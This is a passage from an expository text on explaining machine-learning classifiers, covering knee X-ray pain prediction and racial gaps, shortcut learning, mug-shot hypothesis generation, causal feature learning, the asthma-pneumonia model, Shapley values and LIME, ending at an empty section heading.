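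The score kept almost all of its advantage when it was reduced to five levels, as many as the grade has, so having too few levels can't be the grade's only fault. The score kept its advantage because it groups the knees differently. The two scales put the same knee at the same level only 49% of the time. The grade's distinctions are therefore the wrong ones for predicting pain, though it could still be a good measure of how far the disease has changed the bones.

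Pierson and colleagues found something similar with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which shows soft tissue that X-rays miss. Readers had scored MRI scans for 22% of the observations, and the researchers summarised these scores as ten yes/no variables. Controlling for those variables removed 2% of the racial gap in this subset, while controlling for the network's score from ordinary X-rays removed 52%. Even a detailed scan can explain little once it is coded as a few variables.

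The network could also have used features that radiologists already score and weighted them better. But its score predicted pain just as strongly after Pierson and colleagues controlled for the grade and the 18 other features (the coefficient went from 0.94 to 0.95). Together, these 19 features accounted for 73% of the variance in the score. However, radiologists had scored most of the 18 only in people with a grade of at least 2 in some knee at some visit. The researchers entered zeros for everyone else, which weakens the check because the values for many of the mildest knees were assumed.

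The score still leaves 84% of the variance in pain unexplained, even though it removes 43% of the racial gap. Both are possible because race accounts for only about 6% of the variance in pain, given 16% Black patients, a gap of 10.6 points and a standard deviation of 16.2. A score can therefore explain much of the difference between the groups while predicting individual patients' pain poorly.

Pierson and colleagues also admitted that they could not say which features of the knee the network was using. They had evidence that the X-rays contained something relevant that the grade missed, but no description that would help a radiologist find it. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, the philosophers Grote and Keeling (2022) object that Pierson and colleagues assume the causes lie within the knee without giving a causal explanation. The objection is fair, since the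 regression shows only that something in the images is correlated with pain.

### Beer, beans and shortcuts

An X-ray of a knee also carries traces of the machine, the clinic and the way the technician took the picture, and a network can use any of them. *Shortcut learning* is the tendency of networks to rely on patterns that predict the label in the training data but have no causal bearing on it, and that may fail elsewhere. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) lists several medical examples. Some networks detected a collapsed lung from the chest drain that doctors had already inserted to treat it. In another case, the identity of the scanner predicted which patients had a hip fracture.

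Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how easily this happens, using the same X-rays as Pierson and colleagues. They trained networks on images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative to "predict" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Dartmouth Health, the researchers' own institution, reports in *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t* that the networks succeeded to a surprising degree. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes the accuracy for beans as "moderate".

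Hill and colleagues attribute the result to confounders, such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. A network could learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. The researchers had little success removing these cues, because the networks switched to others. Hill concluded that for anyone using such models to discover new medical patterns, "the burden of proof just goes way up".

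The same could happen with pain. Suppose one site recruits more Black patients, and its patients also report more pain. A network that recognises the site from the image would then predict pain and shrink the racial gap without using anything about the knee. The checks on bins and known features would not catch this, because they show only that the score contains information the grade doesn't, which would also be true if the network used a shortcut.

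### How far the checks answer the objection

Pierson and colleagues anticipated part of the problem three years before Hill and colleagues published. They controlled for the recruitment site and the visit, along with age, sex, marital status, body mass index, past injuries and surgery, smoking and drinking. With these controls, the coefficient on the network's score fell from 0.94 to 0.77 and remained highly significant. The controls cover the site and, roughly, the year, two of the cues that Hill and colleagues found, but they don't include the make of the X-ray machine.

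The more demanding check trained the network on four sites and tested it on the fifth, for each site in turn. Recognising a site helps a network little when it is tested only on patients from a site it has not seen. On average, the score still removed 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade, and it predicted pain better than the grade at every site. The systematic review *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* does not accept a held-out site of this study as independent, because all the sites share imaging protocols and quality control. The network could therefore do well on this test by using a shortcut common to all five sites.

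A heat map is less reassuring, because a network can respond to the right region and still use the wrong feature there, as *Mask of Truth* found with photographs of the eye. Pierson and colleagues made one by covering parts of the image in turn and recording how much the prediction changed, and found that the joint and its surroundings mattered most. Hill and colleagues also produced such maps for their predictions about eating refried beans.

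Race is a harder problem than the recruitment site. Cajas and colleagues cite work in which networks identified patients' race from chest X-rays, so this network might have identified race from knee X-rays and predicted more pain for Black patients. Pierson and colleagues replied that the score still predicted pain, with a coefficient of 0.83, after they controlled for race, income and education, and that it predicted pain better than the grade did within each group.

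That shows the score does more than detect race, but part of the 43% could still come from detecting race. In the regression, a score reduces the gap by exactly b times the difference between the groups' average scores. If the network added five points of predicted pain for every Black patient, b would stay the same, because it depends only on comparisons within each group. But the difference in averages would grow, so the score would seem to explain more of the gap.

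Another experiment by Pierson and colleagues addresses this better, although they ran it for a different reason. They retrained the network on data with no Black patients, so it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. Its score still removed about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large samples that included Black patients removed 4.9 times as much as the grade. Pierson and colleagues credit the difference to diverse data, which is plausible if some kinds of damage are rare among white patients, but a network that recognised race would produce the same difference.

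The score also predicted which knees would later get a worse grade, even among knees that started with the same grade. The effect was small, but a shortcut based on the clinic or the patient's background would probably not predict this worsening so directly. Overall, the evidence suggests that the X-rays show painful damage that the grade misses. It is less certain how much of the racial gap this damage accounts for, but 20–30% is easier to defend than 43%.

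### Evidence from other knees

An earlier study, *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers* (Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues, 2018), found no such advantage for automated measurement in 2,756 people from a separate American cohort, the Multicentre Osteoarthritis Study. It measured success by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with pain above a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing scores 50%. For pain that patients reported consistently, experts' gradings reached 73.9% and the best automated analysis 73.1%.

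This result does not directly contradict Pierson and colleagues, because Minciullo and colleagues compared their automated features with 36 expert gradings, not the Kellgren–Lawrence grade alone, and did not study racial gaps. They also decided in advance to measure the shape and texture of the bones, whereas the later network could form its own features. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that a computer will find more in an X-ray than experts do.

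The unexplained remainder also depends on how researchers measure the outcome. When patients reported their pain once, the experts' gradings reached an AUC of only 62.8–66.7%. The AUC rose to 73.9% when researchers asked three times and kept only the people who gave the same answer each time. Some of this rise probably reflects easier cases, since only 1,066 people remained, but a patient's answer on one day is evidently a noisy measure of knee pain.

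*Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs* (Salman, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent support, using a different outcome. Among patients at Emory, an American health system, who were about to have one knee replaced, the study predicted whether the other knee would need replacing within five years. Clinical records alone gave an AUC of 0.68, and a single frontal X-ray gave 0.84. Among knees with grades 3 and 4, 11% of the third with the lowest predicted risk were replaced, compared with 53% of the third with the highest.

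So the image again contained information that the grade discarded, although here the grade came from an automated classifier and not a radiologist. Salman and colleagues tested for one kind of shortcut by blanking out anything that looked like printed text, which made almost no difference. When they blacked out the joint, the AUC fell only to 0.80. They describe these analyses as exploratory. The useful signal may lie in the surrounding bone and the alignment of the leg, or it may have nothing to do with anatomy. The people who decide whether to operate have usually looked at the X-ray, so a network may also predict operations partly by using the same features that surgeons notice.

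The grade still defines what counts as unexplained pain. *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) uses records from the same health system to sort 20,030 patients into three types. Patients in the "pain-dominant" type have pain out of proportion to the damage on their X-rays. Black patients make up 54% of this type and about 30% of each of the others.

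Alkhatatbeh and colleagues measured the disproportion by predicting each patient's pain from grade, age, sex and race, then subtracting the prediction from the reported pain. The pain-dominant patients reported 2.4 points more pain than predicted on a ten-point scale. If Pierson and colleagues are right, some of that extra pain is in proportion to damage that the grade doesn't record. Because race is one of the predictors, any racial gap in pain that the grade doesn't explain becomes part of the pain a Black patient is "expected" to have.

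### Putting names to the remainder

Pierson and colleagues could not name what their network had detected. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a procedure for naming what a network detects. They applied it to judges' decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, about whether defendants await trial in jail. By law, these decisions should depend on a prediction of the defendant's risk.

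Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network to predict the judge's decision from the defendant's mug shot alone. Judges are inconsistent, so their decisions are not fully predictable, but the mug shot accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation. Detention rates in the top and bottom quarters of the network's predictions differed by 20.4 percentage points, compared with only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. The claim is about how judges behave, and Ludwig and Mullainathan stress that they are not predicting defendants' behaviour from their faces.

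They then controlled for what people already knew about faces, including age, gender, race, skin colour and four traits that psychologists had studied: how dominant, trustworthy, attractive and competent a face looks. These features explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions, and controlling for them barely reduced its power to predict the judges' decisions. Controlling for the guesses of people who had looked at the mug shots and tried to predict the decisions also made little difference. Like Pierson and colleagues, the researchers now had a signal that the available features did not explain.

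Two real mug shots differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant to the decision. To make the signal visible, Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore altered each mug shot by computer to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention as much as possible while changing little else. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) describes this morphing as based on generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic artificial images.

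To avoid projecting their own ideas onto the pairs, the researchers paid online workers to interpret them. The workers guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted risk and were told whether they were right. Their accuracy soon rose from slightly above chance to nearly 70%. When they then described the difference in their own words, many said it was how well-groomed the person looked. A separate group rated real mug shots for grooming, and the ratings correlated with the network's predictions.

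Ludwig and Mullainathan then produced new pairs that did not differ in grooming, and the workers named a second feature, a heavy or wide face. Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often, even after controls for demographics and the known facial features. Detention rates differed between the top and bottom quarters by 5.5 percentage points for grooming and 7 for heaviness. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known of either pattern.

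Once a feature has a name, researchers can ask people to rate it and can vary it in experiments, neither of which Pierson and colleagues could do. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked volunteers to act as judges and showed them criminal records with randomly altered mug shots. The volunteers detained more of the defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. This is evidence that such features can affect decisions, but the volunteers were not judges, and Ludwig and Mullainathan leave the causes of real judges' decisions to later work.

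The two named features explain far more of the network's predictions than any other variable except gender. They still leave part of the predictions unexplained, and Ludwig and Mullainathan expect that many more features could account for it. The procedure can find only features that the morphing can draw and that enough workers describe in similar words. *The Measurement Revolution* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that both hypotheses held up on reserved test data. It also describes newer procedures that use language models to propose hypotheses, and statistical methods for testing hypotheses generated from data.

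## When a predictive feature is not a cause

A low barometer reading predicts a storm, but moving the needle down doesn't cause one. Chalupka and colleagues use this example to show that a feature can predict an outcome very well without affecting it. Accuracy, grouping loss and mutual information don't measure this difference, because they depend only on how often each label occurs with each value of a feature. The difference matters for explanation because people often ask why something happened so they can change it or prevent it next time.

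### Observing and intervening

*Observing* that a variable has some value picks out the cases that already have it. An *intervention* sets the variable from outside, overriding whatever would normally determine its value. When a barometer's needle is low, air pressure is usually low too, and low pressure brings storms. If someone turns the needle down on randomly chosen days, those days will be no stormier than others. In the usual notation, P(storm | needle low) is high, while P(storm | do(needle low)) is the ordinary chance of a storm. The two differ because air pressure is a *confounder*, a common cause of the reading and the storm.

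Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, take their account of explanation from the philosopher James Woodward. On this account, X helps to explain Y if, under suitable background conditions, some intervention on X would change the distribution of Y. This gives explanation a direction, which correlation lacks. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but not the other way around, although each predicts the other equally well. Premise 2 of the argument from cells relied on the same idea, applied to a classifier's output.

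Whether a feature is a cause also depends on the outcome. A barometer reading has no effect on the weather, but it may well cause someone to pack an umbrella.

### Painting bars into images

So far, the bar example has included only the observed chances of label 1, which are 0 for images with neither bar, 1/3 for vertical only, 2/3 for horizontal only and 1 for both. Chalupka and colleagues generate these chances with two hidden switches, each on half the time. One switch adds a vertical bar to the image and also makes label 1 more likely. The other only adds a horizontal bar. The label depends on the first switch and on whether the image has a horizontal bar, but not on the vertical bar itself.

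Now suppose someone paints the images by hand without changing the switches. The first switch is on for half of her images, whichever bars she paints. The chance of label 1 is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/6 with a horizontal bar and 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 without one. Adding a vertical bar changes neither probability.

| Image | Chance of label 1 when observed | Chance of label 1 when painted |
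|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | 0 | 1/6 |
| Vertical only | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Horizontal only | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Both bars | 1 | 5/6 |

The observational partition groups images by the middle column and has four cells. The *causal partition* groups them by the last column, so images share a cell if painting them would have the same effect on the label. It has two cells, one for images with a horizontal bar and one for the rest.

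Chalupka and colleagues define the *visual cause* as the variable that records which causal cell an image is in. Their *spurious correlate* records the differences between observational cells within the same causal cell. Here the visual cause is the horizontal bar and the spurious correlate is the vertical bar. Together they contain all the image's information about the label, so a classifier that only has to predict should use both.

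A learner that receives only the vertical-bar feature outputs 2/3 for images with the bar and 1/3 for the others. The bar's presence correctly explains an output of 2/3, because adding the bar to an image without one would raise the output from 1/3 to 2/3. The same explanation is false for the image's label, because adding the bar doesn't change the label. The feature allows one true causal statement about the label, that the bar has no effect on it, but this explains no outcome, and the vocabulary lacks the feature that does affect the label.

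Even when a feature is a cause, a classifier's outputs can misstate the size of its effect. The horizontal-bar classifier's outputs of 5/6 and 1/6 match the effects of painting because the two switches are independent. Suppose the switches tend to agree, so that four in five images with a horizontal bar also have a vertical one, while each bar still appears in half of all images. The classifier would then output 0.93 and 0.07, but painting would still give 5/6 and 1/6. Chalupka and colleagues make the same point with a world of just two images, one black and one white. Both partitions separate the two images, yet the observed probabilities differ from the effects of an intervention.

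### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

Without access to the switches, a researcher could find the causal partition by painting every possible image and recording the label. This is infeasible even for tiny images, because a 10 by 10 grid of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possibilities. The *Causal Coarsening Theorem* reduces this work. For almost all probability distributions of the assumed form that produce a given observational partition, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one, meaning that each causal cell is a union of observational cells. In these cases, images that give the same prediction of the label also have the same effect on it.

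A researcher can therefore learn the predictive distinctions from ordinary observations, then intervene on one image from each observational cell to find out which distinctions are causal. The bar example requires four such experiments.

The theorem assumes that a finite set of hidden variables generates the image, and that the image, perhaps together with some of those variables, then determines the label. The label must come after the image and must not appear in it, which rules out the label causing the image. All variables take a limited number of values. *Causal Macro Variables*, by Eberhardt, Chalupka and Perona, adds that the theorem needs a technical assumption about the nature of the confounding. The theorem is useful because it allows for confounding.

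The reason it holds is fairly simple. If h stands for the state of the hidden variables, the observed chance of label 1 for image i is

sum over h of P(label 1 | i, h) × P(h | i),

and the chance after painting the image is

sum over h of P(label 1 | i, h) × P(h).

Two images with different effects on a label can have the same observed chance of that label only if confounding exactly cancels the difference. Suppose images A and B are equally common, and a hidden switch is on half the time. For A, the chance of label 1 is 0.4 with the switch off and 0.8 with it on. For B, it is 0.2 and 0.6. Painting an image doesn't affect the switch, so the chance of label 1 is 0.6 after painting A and 0.4 after painting B. If the switch is on for a quarter of the observed As and three-quarters of the observed Bs, both have an observed chance of 0.5, and the theorem fails. If it is on for 26% of the As and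 74% of the Bs, the chances are 0.504 and 0.496, and the theorem holds.

Chalupka and colleagues prove the general case by writing such a cancellation as a polynomial equation in the probabilities. The solutions to such an equation take up no volume in the space of possible distributions, just as a curve takes up no area in a square. "Almost all" means all except a set with no volume. Chalupka and colleagues also construct some of these exceptions.

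An exact cancellation may still be more common than you would expect from its volume, because some systems produce one by design. A thermostat makes a furnace burn more fuel on colder days, so the indoor temperature hardly varies with either the fuel or the weather. Near-cancellations are also a practical problem, because a researcher would need about 31,000 images of each kind for the gap between 0.504 and 0.496 to reach two standard errors. With fewer, she would probably put A and B in the same cell, run one experiment for both, and get the effect of one of them wrong.

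Chalupka and colleagues tried the procedure on simulated images of bars. They trained a network on the causal labels, then used it to alter images as little as possible while changing their effect. At first, almost 40% of the alterations failed. The researchers then measured the true effects of the altered images and added the results to the training data. After 20 rounds of this, about 6% failed. The trained network changed the horizontal bar and ignored the vertical one. The theorem therefore provided a starting point for learning, but the network needed many more experiments before it worked reliably on altered images.

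The set-up fits cases in which somebody reacts to an image, such as volunteers deciding whether to detain a person after looking at an altered mug shot, but not the knee X-rays. Painting a lesion onto an X-ray doesn't change the patient's pain, so by the definition above every feature of the X-ray is a spurious correlate of pain. The relevant intervention would be on the knee, because the X-ray is only evidence about it.

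Some features are too coarse for an intervention on them to have a definite effect. Eberhardt and colleagues illustrate this with total cholesterol, an example they take from Spirtes and Scheines. The total combines HDL and LDL cholesterol, which have opposite effects on heart disease, so the effect of raising it depends on which kind goes up. They conclude that total cholesterol isn't a cause of heart disease. If HDL and LDL had the same effect, the total could be a cause. A bank's feature "owes money" might have a similar problem if mortgages and credit-card debts affect default differently.

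### Which distinctions are worth keeping

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, object that the causal partition does not depend on what people want to do with it. They invent a table of the ages at which people would die if someone made them smoke Marlboro, smoke another brand or not smoke. The last column follows from the utility they assign to each combination of habit and age.

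| Habit | Dies before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 | 1,772 |
| Other brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 | 1,729 |
| No smoking | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 | 1,947 |

The causal partition separates the two brands because their probabilities differ slightly, although the single category "smoker" would be enough for most purposes. Chalupka and colleagues also group outcomes in their later work. The same kind of rule groups death before 50 with death after 90 because the two are equally likely in every row, even though anyone planning a life would treat them as different outcomes.

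Kinney and Watson propose merging causes when this doesn't lower the best expected utility the person can achieve, and merging outcomes when she values them equally. This merges the two brands but keeps early and late deaths separate. They also reanalysed Chalupka and colleagues' data on Pacific winds and sea temperatures, in which the original method had found four wind patterns. For an imaginary person who strongly prefers a sea temperature of 26°C, the new method singled out only the westerly wind that helps cause El Niño.

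One objection to a method that starts from someone's preferences is that it only returns those preferences. One answer is that scientific discovery always serves some goal. That seems right about the choice of vocabulary, since preferences determine which differences are worth mentioning. But they don't change the causal facts, and experiments still have to show what each habit does.

Their rule for causes can also be too coarse. It sorts every option into "best" or "not best", so it doesn't help a smoker who can't quit choose a brand, even though one has a higher utility in the table. The causal partition can likewise be too coarse for someone who cares about the action as well as its result. If two brands had identical effects on health but one cost twice as much, the partition would merge them, although a buyer would want to distinguish them.

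Eberhardt and colleagues regard the causal partition as a privileged level because it keeps exactly the causal information in the finer description, but they let researchers first coarsen the outcome to suit their purposes. If the outcome is only whether someone dies between 50 and 69, both brands have a probability of 0.25 and fall into the same cell.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients had a high risk of dying, so that they could be admitted and the others treated as outpatients. One of the systems learned readable rules, including that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which was so effective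 that they died less often than other patients.

The pattern in the data was real, but a hospital that acted on it would have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which the researchers assumed had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct for it, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what other patterns like it the networks contained.

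Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 14,199 patients from the same project. The model adds up a score for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and a doctor can view each score as a graph. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843), and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. The 46 features covered medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. One recorded whether the patient came in through the emergency room, but none recorded intensive care or any other treatment.

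Some invented numbers show how the reversal works.

| | Risk of death with intensive care | Risk with ordinary care | Share who get intensive care | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 6% | 20% | 90% | 7.4% |
| No asthma | 4% | 12% | 10% | 11.2% |

Among patients who receive the same care, asthma raises the risk by 2 points in one column and 8 in the other. A model with no feature for care can learn only the last column, where asthma seems to lower the risk by nearly 4 points.

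Unlike the vertical bar, which has no direct or indirect effect on the label, asthma may affect it. If asthma leads to better care and better care saves lives, then asthma reduces deaths, as long as the hospital keeps treating asthmatics the same way. But the project was meant to find out what would happen to patients treated at home. That is a question about intervening on care, and the model had no feature for care.

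The readable model let a doctor see the asthma score and recognise that something was wrong. It could not show why, and the reason came from people who knew how the hospital treated its patients. The explanation was entirely faithful to the model but was still limited to the model's input features.

Caruana and colleagues suspect the same problem with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which also lower the predicted risk. A blood test for kidney function is a clearer example. The model assigns a lower risk to patients who didn't have the test, probably because doctors don't order it for people who look healthy. Cancelling a patient's test would lower the model's prediction without improving the patient's health.

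Doctors can edit such a model by setting the asthma score to zero or making it positive. The data don't determine the right value, so the edit relies on medical judgement. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit that gives asthmatics an average risk, and calls it conservative because one might argue that their risk should be above average. It offers earlier and more intensive care only as a possible reason for their lower predicted risk before the edit. Removing the feature and retraining the model might not solve the problem, because related features such as wheezing could reproduce part of the same pattern.

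*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding the missing feature, after which a retrained model would probably show asthma raising the risk. That is plausible but untested. If nearly all asthmatics went to intensive care, the few who didn't may have had unusually mild pneumonia. The hospital also decides on care after the model makes its prediction, so doctors would have to enter a hypothetical value, such as "no intensive care", and rely on an estimate for a kind of patient that was rare in the training data.

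### Causes of the model's output

Interventions are much easier when the goal is to explain a model's output, because anyone who can run the model can change its inputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, base their account of Shapley values on this fact. They distinguish a loan applicant's real properties from the numbers entered into the program. The numbers cause the output however the real properties affect one another, so an analyst can study the numbers' effects without knowing what causes default.

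Suppose a bank records whether each applicant is employed (1) or not (0) in two features, x₁ from the application form and x₂ from the tax office. The two always agree, and half of the applicants are employed. The model outputs x₁. For an employed applicant, the output is 1, which is 1/2 above the average, so the two features share a credit of 1/2. The Shapley method reveals the features in both orders and averages the credit each receives.

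Under the observational rule, revealing x₁ first raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, and x₂ then adds nothing. If x₂ comes first, the expected output also rises to 1, because anyone who knows x₂ can infer x₁, and x₁ then adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets a credit of 1/4. Under the interventional rule, setting x₂ to 1 leaves x₁ at its usual mix of values, so the expected output stays at 1/2 and x₁ gets all the credit.

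| Rule | Credit for x₁ (used by the model) | Credit for x₂ (a copy the model ignores) |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Interventional | 1/2 | 0 |

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the observational rule is wrong for measuring what a model's output depends on. They criticize the theory behind SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values. Its developers justified it with the observational rule and used the interventional rule as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to approximate the observational rule more closely, which Janzing and colleagues think made the method worse.

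The observational credit also depends on which features the analyst lists. If the bank adds a third copy of the employment record, each copy gets 1/6, although the model and the applicant haven't changed. When Chen and colleagues added body mass index to the analysis of their mortality model, which didn't use it, the other features got less credit. They also see this sensitivity as a way to detect stand-ins for a missing feature. If a bank leaves race out of its model but uses features that stand in for it, the observational rule can still give race some credit.

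Critics of the interventional rule object that it tests the model on impossible cases, such as an applicant who is employed according to the form but not according to the tax office. These cases do not appear in the training data, and the model's output on them may not affect any real applicant. This makes the interventional credits a weaker description of how the bank treats people, but not of what the program would do with those inputs. The objection makes no difference in the example, where the model's output never depends on x₂, but it can matter a great deal for a flexible model with many correlated inputs.

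In their gene example, Chen and colleagues also fitted a different linear model, one that spreads its weights over correlated genes instead of keeping one from each group. The interventional rule then spread the credit over those genes too. A biologist who wants the credit spread this way can therefore switch to such a model and still have an explanation that is true to it.

Neither rule shows which feature would matter if someone intervened in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) notes that the interventional rule ignores causal relations between the real features, and proposes a version that includes them. Suppose a clerk fills in the application form from the tax record. Correcting the tax record would then change the form, and therefore the output, so the causal version gives each feature 1/4. If the tax office instead copies from the form, changing the tax record does not affect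 the output, so the tax record (x₂) gets 0. The data are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to learn the direction of copying from another source.

### Causes among features the model never receives

An analyst can set employment to 1 in a spreadsheet, but no single input to an image classifier corresponds to "curved beak" or "fluid in the lung". *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) treats a classifier as a causal model with two levels, inputs and output, and assumes that the inputs do not causally affect one another. This assumption is reasonable for pixels, because changing one leaves the others unchanged. But high-level features often affect one another, as when one disease process leads to another finding on the X-ray.

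Editing an image can sometimes test a high-level feature directly. Sani and colleagues describe how Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". When someone crudely recoloured the skin light beige, the label changed to "monocular". This is good evidence that skin colour affected the label, although a crude edit may also change the contrast or the outline of the hand. Chalupka and colleagues require an intervention on one high-level feature to leave the other relevant ones unchanged, and admit that this is sometimes impossible.

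Sani and colleagues offer a method for when nobody can make such edits. An analyst chooses a list of high-level features, labels the images with them, and records the model's prediction for each image. An algorithm called FCI then searches for causal relations. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if the two variables are statistically independent, either outright or when some of the others are held fixed. The pattern of the remaining links narrows down their directions. The analyst also supplies the background knowledge that a prediction can't cause the contents of the image.

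The model has no hidden inputs, but the analyst chooses which high-level features to list, and an omitted feature may affect both the prediction and a listed feature. The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm has to allow for this, so it distinguishes between features that cause the prediction, features that only share an unmeasured cause with the prediction, and features for which the data can't determine the relationship. If FCI finds no link between a feature and the prediction, the two are independent given some subset of the other features.

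Sani and colleagues tested this on simulated images of horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles, with a classifier built to depend only on the two kinds of bar. They then left horizontal bars off the list of features. In these images, horizontal bars and circles both make triangles more likely, so triangles predict the classifier's output without affecting it. FCI correctly reported that triangles don't cause the output and that the two share an unmeasured cause. It reported vertical bars as a possible cause.

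Circles are correlated with triangles but unrelated to the output. If triangles affected the output, circles would be related to it too, through the triangles. Something that isn't on the list of features must therefore connect triangles and the output. The method thus showed that the list was incomplete, although it didn't identify the missing feature. This inference required a feature like circles on the list, and it assumed *faithfulness*, meaning that no causal effects cancel out exactly. The "almost all" in the Causal Coarsening Theorem excludes similar coincidences.

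The tests on real images are harder to assess because nobody knows the right answer. For a classifier of birds, Sani and colleagues used 26 features of the birds' appearance. In the text, they list size, eye colour and bill shape among the most stable possible causes of the prediction, but in a caption they list wing shape and wing pattern. They also note that the graph varied between samples of the data.

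For a pneumonia classifier, Sani and colleagues used 120 chest X-rays with pneumonia and 119 without, along with seven findings from radiologists' reports. Their analysis identified collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lung and cloudy patches in the lung as stable possible causes. They find this reassuring because doctors associate all three with pneumonia. However, they had chosen comparison images whose reports contained no findings, so any of the seven findings could appear only in a patient with pneumonia. The result is weak evidence about what the network was using, because there were few images, they were selected in this way, and nobody edited an X-ray to check.

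Sani and colleagues also show that, in this setting, a Shapley value can be wrong when a feature is left out, even if it accounts for causal relations. In their example, three high-level features affect the prediction, directly or through each other. When the analyst leaves one out, another can get zero credit for a particular case although its true credit isn't zero.

*A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) also explains models by searching for causal structure, but makes the stronger assumption that the analysis includes every common cause of the recorded variables. The simulation with the missing horizontal bar violates this assumption. The paper does say that the assumption deserves critical examination, and it presents the resulting graphs as hypotheses rather than confirmed causes.

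*Causal Discovery for Explainable AI* (2026) argues for such methods on the grounds that SHAP and similar techniques capture only associations, and so do not show whether a feature influences the outcome or merely correlates with its causes. This criticism is fair if the outcome is something in the world, such as default or death. If the outcome is the model's output, the interventional rule does measure influence, provided the features are the model's inputs.

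*ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) applies Shapley values to confounding itself. It estimates how much each recorded variable contributes to the differences between patients who received a treatment and patients who didn't, which could help researchers decide what to adjust for or measure in the next study. The paper warns against reading the values as proof that the adjustment is sufficient. In a study of intensive care for pneumonia, the method could divide the measured confounding among asthma, age and blood pressure, but it would assign nothing to a doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient looked very ill, even if that impression had decided who received intensive care.

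## Explaining a trained classifier in chosen terms

The second bank in the opening example had exact ages but wrote its letters in terms of two age bands, so the letters could not describe its classifier correctly. Analysts who explain image networks or large tabular models face much the same problem. These classifiers use thousands of pixels or dozens of exact numbers, too many to include in a readable explanation, so the analysts have to choose coarser terms.

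### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method for doing this, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It explains one output at a time by fitting a surrogate to the classifier's behaviour around that case. For a photograph, the steps are:

1. An algorithm divides the photograph into regions of similar neighbouring pixels. The explanation will refer only to these regions.
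2. LIME makes many variants of the photograph by switching random sets of regions off, which in practice means painting over them. Each variant gets a code, with a 1 for every region left on and a 0 for every region painted over.
3. It runs the classifier on each variant and records the probability of the class in question.
4. It gives each variant a weight, which is smaller the more the variant differs from the original.
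5. It fits a linear model that predicts the probability from the code. The coefficients of this model are the explanation, and a large positive one means that leaving the region on raises the probability.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

sum over variants z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where f(z) is the classifier's output for the variant, z′ is the variant's code and π(z) is its weight. A cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the explanation short.

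In one example, an image network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and the regions with large coefficients showed that the fretboard caused the error.

For a text, the parts are words, and switching one off means deleting it. Numbers in a table need more preparation, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes it in detail. By default, the software divides each feature into four bins that hold equal shares of the data. It makes a variant by picking a random bin for each feature and then a value inside that bin. It codes the feature as 1 if this value falls in the same bin as the explained case and 0 otherwise.

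Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the surrogate finds what the classifier uses. They trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews that relied on at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that the fitting works, but no evidence about coarse terms, because the classifiers and the explanations both used words.

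### What regions, bins and coefficients leave out

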